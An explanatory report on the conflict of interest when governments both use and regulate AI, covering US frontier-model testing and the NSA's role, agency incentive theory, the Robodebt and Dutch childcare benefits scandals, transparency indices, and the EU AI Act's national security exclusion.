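# Conflicts of interest when states both use and regulate advanced AI

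## What is the conflict when a state both uses and regulates AI?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to defend their computer networks, carry out surveillance and process benefit claims. They also write the laws on AI and run the bodies that enforce them. A state that uses or buys AI and also regulates it has a dual role, and the two parts of that role can conflict. A department that wants a new system running by next month has a reason to dislike a rule that would delay it. If the same government writes or applies the rule, the department's wish to avoid the delay may influence the officials who decide.

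Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI governance in the public sector*, described a state that both uses and regulates AI as being in a double bind. It has a duty to protect citizens from harmful algorithms but is also tempted to use algorithms to make itself more efficient, so it must "govern algorithms, while governing by algorithms". They studied immigration control in Canada, employment services in Poland and digital services in Finland. Van Noordt and colleagues, in *Policy initiatives for artificial intelligence*, observed that policy debate mostly treats governments as facilitators or regulators of private AI, and much less often as users of AI.

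### Conflict of interest in an institution

Most people associate a conflict of interest with private gain. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement to work with the US government's AI Safety Institute while DOGE, his cost-cutting drive in government, threatened the institute's future, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). The remedies for this kind of conflict apply to the individual, who sells their shares or leaves the decision to somebody else.

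An institution can have a conflict of interest even if nobody in it stands to gain financially. The usual definition comes from medicine. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment or action on a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose the job exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare. For an AI regulator, it is protecting the public. The secondary interest is the state's own wish to have and use the system. That wish may be legitimate, as national defence is, but it still creates a conflict because it bears on a judgment that should rest on other grounds.

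A conflict of interest is a risk of undue influence and, as the National Academies committee stressed, does not imply actual bias or misconduct. A state's dual role therefore does not prove that any particular decision was biased. To prove bias, a critic would have to show that the regulator would have decided differently if the state had no stake in the outcome, which requires evidence about the regulator's reasons or a pattern over many decisions. The committee judged the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence was and how serious the resulting harm would be.

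### Four roles and many bodies

A state can have four roles in AI. It is a user when an agency runs a system in its own work. Such an agency is legally called a deployer, as distinct from the developer that built the system. The state is a buyer when it chooses a supplier and agrees on the price and terms. It is a promoter when it tries to grow a national AI industry. It is a regulator when it sets rules, tests products or punishes breaches.

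These roles come with different interests. A user wants capable AI soon. A buyer wants a supplier that will accept its terms and still be in business in five years. A promoter wants its own companies to beat foreign ones. Only the regulator's main job is to keep outsiders safe. Governments freely combine these roles. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the UK's action plan for AI aims for public bodies to "pilot and scale" AI services and for the government to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". The same government has signed a deal with OpenAI and a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, two leading US developers, to improve public services.

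A state is made up of many bodies. A tax office that uses AI has no power over a regulator in another ministry with its own budget and governing law, so the conflict between them is weak. The conflict is strongest when one body both uses and regulates AI, or when the user and the regulator answer to the same superior, who wants both to use AI and to regulate it.

British public bodies that buy AI also came to regulate it, almost by default. In a March 2023 White Paper, the UK government declined to pass new AI laws or create an AI regulator, and no existing regulator was responsible for overseeing how public bodies adopt AI. Safeguards therefore depended on the contracts those bodies signed. In the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, Albert Sanchez-Graells found that this gave buyers a "structural conflict of interest", because they need the system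 to go live and that need can override the protection of individual rights. He thought the conflict was especially acute where buyers also had to build up a national industry.

### Frontier models and the tests before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise case files and look for weak points in a computer network. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of data but cannot predict everything it will be able to do, so someone has to test it to find out.

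In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside body access to a model before general release so that it can do some of the testing. The testers set the model tasks in a dangerous field, such as breaking into a practice network, and look for ways around its safeguards. They report what they find, and the developer can then repair, restrict or delay the model. Frontier oversight is the broader term for all the testing, rules and enforcement aimed at severe risks from advanced models.

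An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compared this with crash tests. The US road-safety regulator crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Frontier AI testing in the United States is looser, and developers take part by agreement. The Commerce Department runs the testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) listed Google, Microsoft and xAI as participants, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2024 agreements the centre had renegotiated.

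AI also differs from cars because a state can want to use the same dangerous capability it needs to regulate. No government wants a car that fails its crash test, but a model that can find unknown flaws in other people's software is valuable to an intelligence agency for the same reason it is dangerous to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that US policy now frames AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

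The White House's five-page Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promotes the American AI industry, directs officials to help agencies gain access to advanced models, and creates a classified process for measuring what those models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models pass the classified threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The NSA also uses AI itself. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described its apparent use of Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, for offensive purposes.

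So the NSA has a stake in the kind of model it has the power to classify, but that power is narrow. The order rules out mandatory licences, and developers who choose to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A biased finding by the NSA could not by itself block a model or force one onto the market. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), raised a separate objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody outside has the means to catch a mistake.

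CAISSI illustrates the case of the common superior. It is not part of the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but they all answer to the president. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would politicise the centre's findings, while others expected it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

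### Five ways the conflict can act

Lawmakers can exempt the state from all or part of a law. An exclusion puts an activity entirely outside the law, while a derogation relaxes only some of the duties, often for the police. The EU's AI Act, which member governments negotiated with the European Parliament, excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Such exemptions can have good reasons, such as the need for military secrecy, so an exemption alone is weak evidence of bias.

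Enforcement against state bodies can be weak, because one public office must act against another, or against itself. Writing for Britain's Socio-Legal Studies Association, Sanchez-Graells pointed out that the unit that uses an AI system usually also enforces the safeguards in the system's contract, and that it may accept lower accuracy or waive a requirement in order to meet its own targets.

A regulator may go easy on a supplier the state depends on. According to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. Anthropic was contesting the finding in court, so the episode is better evidence that an agency may use a product it needs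 despite an official warning than that officials spared a dangerous firm.

A state that withholds the results of its AI tests also withholds evidence that outsiders could use to judge its own decisions. Some secrecy is justified, since a published account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that officials told the US testing centre in 2026 to pause its public reports on models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government had not released the testing framework it completed in August.

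A state can also use its regulatory power to bargain over a purchase. An ordinary customer who dislikes a seller's terms can only refuse to buy, but a state can threaten the seller's business with other customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reported that the Pentagon applied its risk label because Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Like leniency toward a supplier, this kind of pressure makes the regulator's decision depend on what the supplier will sell to the state.

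### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a regulator can measure harm and benefit on one scale, and it blocks a model when expected harm exceeds public benefit. To use illustrative figures, if a model has an expected harm of 100 and a public benefit of 80, a neutral regulator blocks it.

Now suppose that the model also has an operational value of 50 to the state, and that the regulator gives this value half weight. The regulator now blocks the model only if expected harm exceeds 80 + (0.5 × 50) = 105, rather than 80. Expected harm is still 100, so the regulator approves a model it would otherwise have blocked.

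Let H be expected harm, B public benefit, V the operational value to the state and w the weight that the regulator gives to V. The neutral regulator blocks a model when H > B. The regulator with a stake blocks it when H > B + wV. With the numbers above, a weight of 0.4 is enough to reverse the decision. At a weight of 0.5, the two regulators still agree on most models. Both approve when harm is 80 or less, and both block when it is above 105. They disagree only when harm is above 80 but no more than 105, so a record of sensible decisions on other models would not rule out bias in these close cases.

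Defenders of the dual role could point out that the state's own operations can benefit the public. A neutral regulator should count such benefits, for example when a model helps to stop attacks on hospitals, and the 80 already includes them. The 50 is what the agency gains beyond that, such as an easier route to its own targets. In practice nobody can separate the two so cleanly, and an official who believes in the agency's mission will tend to see all of V as public benefit. The bias may instead affect the estimate of harm. A regulator could apply the neutral rule but estimate the harm at 78, and outsiders who saw only the approval could not detect the bias.

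The state's stake can also make the regulator stricter. A state that values being one of the few to have a hacking tool has a reason to hold back its general release. If that exclusivity is worth 50 and the regulator gives it half weight, the most harm the regulator will accept falls from 80 to 55. It then blocks a model with a harm of 60 that a neutral regulator would approve.

### Agencies with several goals

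A state's interest in using AI can influence how it regulates AI even without corruption. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) uses the economics of delegation to explain why public agencies with several goals neglect some of them. A principal (here mainly the US Congress) gives tasks to an agent (the agency). The principal cannot watch everything the agency does, so it rewards and punishes what it can observe, through budgets, hearings and changes to the agency's powers.

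An agency's tasks can be complements, where work on one makes another easier, or substitutes, where it makes another harder. Some results are also much easier to measure than others. Drawing on a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, Biber concluded that agencies will do too little on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easy to measure. This happens even if the agency shares the aims of Congress and no industry has captured it, because the distortion comes from the system of rewards, which Congress needs because it cannot be sure of the agency's loyalty. Biber's examples include the Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also approve good ones quickly, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which must encourage air travel and keep it safe.

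Biber did not write about AI, but frontier oversight closely fits his unfavourable case. An agency can count the software flaws that a model has found or the claims that it has processed, but not the disasters that a delayed release prevented. Caution and speed are also substitutes whenever a test delays deployment. An agency could try to develop better measures of safety, but Biber expected habit, the agency's sense of its mission and its staff's professional outlook to hinder such efforts. Some goals may also never be easy to measure.

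Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) examined a broad set of US federal agencies statistically and found that those with more programmes performed worse. The likely reason was that these agencies more often had to both support and restrain the same people or firms. Carrigan also found that their staff were less certain how their work served the agency's goals. A government that depends on an AI developer as a supplier while testing that developer's models is in much the same position. However, the study compared agencies by their programmes and did not isolate those that regulate a technology they use.

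The obvious remedy is structural separation, which places the regulator in a body with no stake in using or promoting what it regulates. But in the formal model in Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), one agency can do better than two even though competing missions harm it, because the tasks behind those missions may need coordination. In the model, coordination matters most when goals are most confused. Cyber testing may be such a case, since the people best able to judge an AI model's skill at hacking are often those who hack for the state.

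Sharkey (2025), in *Regulatory insights from governmental uses of AI*, went further and argued that using AI can make the state a more credible regulator. US agencies already work as researchers, purchasers, users and developers of AI. What they learn can help them decide when and how to regulate, and companies may have more confidence in rules from a government that knows the technology. Her argument about knowledge is compatible with Biber's argument about incentives, because an agency may understand a model better than any outsider and still have a reason to approve it.

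Biber's framework allows for arrangements between full merger and full separation. A second agency can be limited to commenting on the operating agency's decisions, or it can have the legal power to block them. In either case, the operating agency keeps its expertise, and an agency with a different mission reviews its work. Biber expected that the power to block would better protect the neglected goal, but would lead to more litigation and take more time from those who must enforce it.

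## What do governments use AI for, and how much of it can the public see?

Nobody has a full count of the AI systems that governments run. In 2020 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, published a report that identified 157 uses of AI in 64 US agencies. By July 2025 the law professor Cary Coglianese was compiling a database of more than 3,000 uses, according to the George Washington Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Differences in counting may explain part of the rise, but his figure also leaves out staff who use chatbots on their own initiative. US agencies also publish inventories of their own uses. In any such count, a program that sorts mail and one that picks out people to investigate are one use each, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI affects people's lives.

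### Defence and intelligence

Armed forces and spy agencies collect far more material than their analysts can look at, and they use much of their AI to sort it. Software picks out vehicles in satellite images and drone video, translates intercepted calls, and forecasts when an aircraft will need repair. Some systems suggest targets. General-purpose models now also write code and search for software flaws.

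Government suppliers now include the developers of frontier models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four companies also take part in the Commerce Department's testing programme, so the US government has been both their customer and their examiner.

Outsiders can find out what such a contract is worth more easily than what the software does. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which assessed 135 countries, contains the broadest attempt to document state misuse of AI. Its researchers looked for AI weapons, AI in armed conflict, and AI-driven cyberattacks and influence operations. They had to rely on public evidence, so their results would not include any use that a military had kept secret.

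### Surveillance and policing

Police use face recognition to find a person in a crowd or to put a name to a photograph. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces on file. If two lists are similar enough, it sends an alert. The police or their supplier set the threshold for similarity. With a looser threshold, the software finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

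Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 10 are on a watchlist. The system recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would send 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so an officer who acted on all of them would stop about 11 innocent people for each wanted one. Adams and colleagues noted that police have wrongly arrested people after flawed matches.

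Police forces use AI to search phone and financial records, and to predict where crimes will happen or who may commit them. Border agencies use it to compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs and to score visa applications for risk.

Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 of the 135 countries had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of this evidence concerned mass biometric surveillance, such as face recognition in public spaces. The 35 include Belarus, China and Myanmar, but also Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

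### Benefits administration

Benefits agencies use software to check eligibility, calculate payments and flag claims that may be fraudulent or mistaken. Coglianese made a good case for this, pointing out that government decisions are often slow and sometimes biased, and that US judges who rule on disability benefits differ widely even within one office. He thought an algorithm could make such decisions fairer if it was transparent and officials had tested it well and kept monitoring it.

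In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials did not meet those conditions. The two cases show how a state responds when its own automated system breaks the law, and what its overseers manage to do about it. They are not evidence of how a frontier model would behave in a benefits office, because Robodebt used simple arithmetic and the Dutch tax authority used a model built for one task.

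### How Robodebt created false debts

In Australia, student and unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for earnings over a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared those figures with what people had reported, going back to the 2010–11 tax year. Where the two differed, it asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not prove their earnings, the department could divide the year's income evenly across the fortnights and demand repayment on that basis. An online system took over much of the work in July 2016.

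A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she stops work to study and claims a student benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she has no income. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 that fortnight. She is entitled to the full A$500 each time and owes nothing.

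Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to earn A$1,000 in each:

- Reduction in benefit: 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$300 a fortnight
- Apparent entitlement: 500 − 300 = A$200 a fortnight
- False debt: 300 × 13 = A$3,900

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case. According to the tax policy website Austaxpolicy, she had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit.

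People who claimed all year could also receive false debts if their work was irregular. Under the same simplified rules, a man who earns A$2,800 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should receive no benefit in the first and A$500 in the second. Averaging treats his income as A$1,400 in both, which reduces his benefit to zero each time and creates a false debt of A$500 every four weeks.

Few claimants had the steady income that averaging assumes. An analysis for the later royal commission, summarised by Austaxpolicy, covered payments from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

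The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 its analysts found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular.

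Officials raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to the Senate report *Accountability and justice*. They pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

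In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The next year, the department told Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that there would be no change in how officials assessed income. The royal commission's explanation, as summarised by the Attorney-General's Department, was that officials were under intense pressure to find savings and ministers had made clear that they wanted this plan.

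The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice. On 1 March it sent that advice with a new opinion that defended averaging as a last resort. It also falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the process to meet its concerns. The Ombudsman had the damaging advice before he published his report in April, but he gave great weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful.

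The royal commission found that Social Services had set out to mislead the Ombudsman. It also found that the acting Ombudsman should have sought outside legal advice, and that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* recounted. Both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

In March 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, correctly ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it also did not apply the reasoning to other claimants. They had little chance of learning about the ruling because the tribunal had no system for publishing important benefits decisions at that level.

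The Ombudsman had a second chance in 2019, when his office drafted a follow-up report with a section on whether the scheme was legal. The head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Later that month government lawyers advised her department that a claimant suing over averaging had good prospects, but she did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

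That claimant had gone to the Federal Court in February 2019. Five days later the department recalculated her debt. The royal commission later concluded that the government had tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. Amato filed her case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion that left the government without an arguable defence. Ministers announced in November that they would stop raising debts solely by averaging, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

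Because of the delay, many more reviews went ahead. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the original online system before 2017 and 928,751 under the two versions that followed. About four in five of these therefore came after the period in which, according to the royal commission, it had become apparent that the scheme was probably illegal. The government that published the response had a political reason to stress the faults of its predecessor, which ran Robodebt, but the figures come from evidence given to the commission.

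The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Its recommendations included a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also proposed that agencies make their algorithms and business rules available to independent experts. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, but declined to repeal the exemption that keeps cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests.

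In a separate inquiry into individual officials, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, March 2026). One had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

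In Robodebt, the conflict of interest was within the departments, which had promised savings and also held the evidence that the savings were unlawful. It did not involve an AI regulator favouring its own government's AI. The Ombudsman was independent of the departments but relied on their account of the law. An AI testing body that has to ask a defence ministry how it uses a model would have the same difficulty.

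### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits as well as collecting taxes. To decide which benefit applications to examine, it used a model that scored each one by how likely it was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this a risk classification model. It used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model adjusted its own scoring based on past applications marked as correct or incorrect.

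Such a model can make one group look riskier just because officials checked it more. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% in each group contain an error. Officials check 400 applications from the first group and find 40 errors, then check 100 from the second and find 10. If every unchecked application is labelled correct in the training data, the error rates appear to be 4% and 1%. The model will then score the first group as four times riskier, officials will check that group even more, and the gap will grow. This example is hypothetical, and the real Dutch data may have had other faults.

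A high score could bring a family under suspicion. The authority stopped suspected families' benefits and demanded large repayments, which drove many of them into poverty. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), the scandal affected thousands of families between 2004 and 2019.

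The authority also kept a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, being on this list raised a person's risk score in the childcare system. People on it could not find out why they were there or defend themselves. An audit found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance".

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was the overseer best placed to act. It is separate from the tax authority and can fine it. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019), it began investigating after a daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven reported concerns, and the investigation became public in May 2019.

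The regulator concluded that the tax authority did not need data on dual nationality to assess claims, fight organised fraud or score risk. Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines, records that the tax authority should have deleted the data by January 2014. The regulator called the model illegal and discriminatory, but according to IAPP it had too few staff to finish its investigation in time to issue a fine at the height of the scandal.

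In November 2021, almost eight years after the deadline for deleting the data, the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It set aside the policy that normally limits such fines to €1 million per breach, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In April 2022 the regulator added a €3.7 million fine for the blacklist, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

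The fines were record sums, but a ministry pays them with public money, so they deter it less than they would a company. Parliament's inquiry had more effect. It found that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", that there was institutional bias, and that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

In 2023, after the resignation and the fines, it emerged that the tax authority had been collecting taxpayers' personal data in another database, the Risk Analysis Model. The regulator responded by placing the authority under closer supervision for five years, according to NL Times' *Data privacy watch dog puts Dutch Tax Authority under increased supervision* (2024).

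The Dutch regulator had the independence and legal powers that reformers usually ask for, and it ruled against the state. Its main weakness was acting late and with too few staff. The government that ran the benefits system also had a say in the regulator's budget, so a conflict of interest could affect staffing. Nothing in the Dutch record shows that ministers deliberately understaffed the regulator.

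### How many countries disclose their systems

Outsiders could have challenged both systems earlier if they had known how the systems worked, but few countries require their governments to disclose this. Adams and colleagues found that 58% of the 135 countries have some kind of framework on AI transparency, but only 18% have one that requires the state to disclose its own algorithmic systems. That was the lowest figure among the 17 policy areas they examined. The next lowest was 26%, for fair and accountable purchasing of AI by public bodies.

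The researchers' explanation is that governments treat AI as something to regulate in the market but do not hold themselves to account for it. This fits the idea of a dual role, but the gap between 58% and 18% overstates the double standard. A framework can be a law, a strategy, a guideline or even a draft, and the researchers found no evidence of operation for 60% of the transparency frameworks. Only about 23% of countries therefore have one that shows any sign of being put into practice.

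The index's treatment of European law also widens the gap. It credits the 21 EU countries it covers with a transparency framework because of EU-wide laws, but it looks for a national rule on disclosure by the state. This could account for up to 16 of the 40 percentage points. Some governments may also publish details of their systems without being required to, and others may ignore a rule they have.

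The figures come from a survey in which researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions about public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, and a separate team reviewed their answers. They identified 376 frameworks and 828 government initiatives. The index gives each country a score out of 100, based mostly on its AI policies and partly on civil society activity and wider conditions such as the rule of law. The average score was about 35.

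Evidence of unacceptable uses lowers the score. The researchers could record one case in each category, such as social scoring, mass biometric surveillance or discriminatory public services. They used the EU AI Act's list of unacceptable uses as a reference but added others, including AI weapons. A government can therefore appear among the 35 countries without having broken its own law.

| Categories with a documented case | Score multiplied by | Loss for a country on 70 points |
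|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| One | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| Two | 0.93 | 4.9 |
| Three | 0.91 | 6.3 |
| Four or more | 0.90 | 7.0 |

The penalty never exceeds 10%, and each additional category adds less to it than the one before. It also ignores scale, so a face recognition system in one city counts the same as a national network, and a hundred cases in one category count the same as one. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty may not reflect the severity of abuse, and that a country with serious violations can still score well.

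Comparing the published final scores with the averages before the penalty shows that the Netherlands and China both received the maximum penalty. The Netherlands still came fifth out of 135, and would have come first without any penalties. The United States and the United Kingdom each lost 7%, the penalty for documented cases in two categories.

The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, a free press and a regulator that publishes its findings, all of which make misuse easier to document. Its documented misuse therefore doesn't imply that Dutch state surveillance is as severe as China's. Adams and colleagues warned of this detection bias, and also that misuse can go unrecorded in countries where nobody is free to investigate. The count of 35 is best read as the number of countries where misuse came to light, and the number where it occurred is probably higher.

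## What does the EU AI Act exempt?

The European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. A tax office that builds its own AI system is both a deployer and a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

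The EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. Its derogations also give some police, border and welfare agencies fewer duties, more secrecy or more time to comply.

The Act became law in 2024, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The amendments postponed many duties but did not change the national security exclusion. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording.

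### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) sets out the exclusion in three paragraphs. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. The second excludes an AI system "where and in so far" as it is sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes a system that has not been put on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, such as a foreign system that supplies analysis to a European intelligence service.

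The exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on who owns it, so a defence ministry is not exempt as an institution. A system that serves both counter-espionage and ordinary policing is not exclusively for national security, so the Act covers it. But because of the words "where and in so far", the Act can cover a police force's use of a piece of software without covering an intelligence agency's use of the same software.

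It is sometimes hard to tell whether a use is exempt. Suppose a defence ministry uses AI to rank applicants for civilian office jobs. Hiring software is on the Act's high-risk list. The ministry could argue that it needs staff to defend the country, and a rejected applicant for an accounting job could reply that bookkeeping is not a defence purpose. The Act defines about 70 terms, but not "defence" or "national security".

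The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a web page that explains the Act, describes the excluded systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. The text of the Act, which a court would follow, is broader. Article 2(3) also excludes a system that an army uses "with or without modification", such as a commercial translation tool that was not designed for war.

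The explanatory passage in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* has no binding force of its own, but courts use such recitals to interpret an article. It covers four situations:

| How the system is sold or used | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold and used only for defence or national security | No | Nobody |
| Sold for defence and also for civilian or police use | Yes | The provider, although defence and security bodies may still use it outside the Act |
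| Made for defence, then put to civilian or police use | Yes, for the new use | The body that puts it to the new use |
| Sold for civilian or police use, then used for defence | Not for the defence use | The provider, for the civilian or police product |

Even temporary civilian use brings a military system inside the Act. Suppose an army has software that spots people in drone footage and lends it to a rescue service for a week after a flood. The rescue service would have to ensure that the software complied with any of the Act's rules that apply to that use. This might be difficult, because the Act didn't require the army's supplier to document how the software works or where it fails.

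### Why private suppliers are covered

The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor as well as the army that hires it. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI without industry. An exclusion for the state alone would therefore have achieved little, because a company that built a high-risk system for an intelligence service would have had to give the national authorities that enforce the Act access to its documentation, training data and sometimes source code. Those authorities could have learned from the supplier most of what the agency wanted to keep secret.

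The drawback is that a company's duties then depend on how its customer describes the work. If a ministry tells a supplier that a surveillance system is for national security, the supplier has little reason to disagree, because agreeing spares it the cost of compliance.

### The treaty and the negotiations

The legal basis is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites this article for both defence and national security but adds different reasons for each. For defence, the stated reason is that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. For national security, the stated reasons are the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already bind them.

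The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems for military purposes. The exclusion for national security was added later that year, when Slovenia chaired the Council, where member governments negotiate EU laws. According to ECNL (2022), a European group that works on civil society law, the Slovenian compromise excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". It also excluded systems made solely for scientific research.

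Using records of closed Council meetings, the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported in January 2025 that France was the leading advocate of a broad exclusion and that several other governments supported it. The final wording emerged in the last stage of talks with the European Parliament. It is wider than the Slovenian text because it names defence, covers any type of entity and applies to products an agency has bought on the open market.

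Governments helped write the exemptions for their own armies and intelligence agencies, which the AI Act would otherwise have covered. However, they had a real claim under the EU treaties to decide such matters themselves.

### Why scholars think the exclusion clashes with case law

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided two cases on what a state may demand from telecoms companies on national security grounds. In *Privacy International*, the campaign group of that name challenged British rules that required companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about calls and locations. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to store such data about all their customers.

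The Court rejected several governments' argument that Article 4(2) put these rules beyond the reach of EU law. It accepted that a state's own security work can fall outside EU law, but held that a rule making a private company process data in a field that EU law regulates does not. It then held that EU law did not allow the British bulk transfers. States could still order general storage for a limited time if they faced a serious, genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, and if a court or independent body could review the order.

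Vogiatzoglou argued in Verfassungsblog that Article 2(3) does not make this distinction. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, the exception covers only what governments do without private actors, whereas the Act also excludes the work of private actors. Vogiatzoglou treated the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act. On that view, the Court could read the exclusion narrowly to fit its case law. In 2021 the Council, which represents member governments, had put a similar exclusion into a draft regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, but the draft never became law.

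A good reply to this argument is that the Court was interpreting a directive that regulates what telecoms companies do with data. In the same judgments, it noted that an older data protection directive had excluded state security work no matter who carried it out. An exclusion's reach therefore depends partly on its wording, and the treaties do not oblige the EU to regulate military AI at all. The case law better supports the claim that Article 4(2) did not require such a wide exclusion than the claim that it forbids one.

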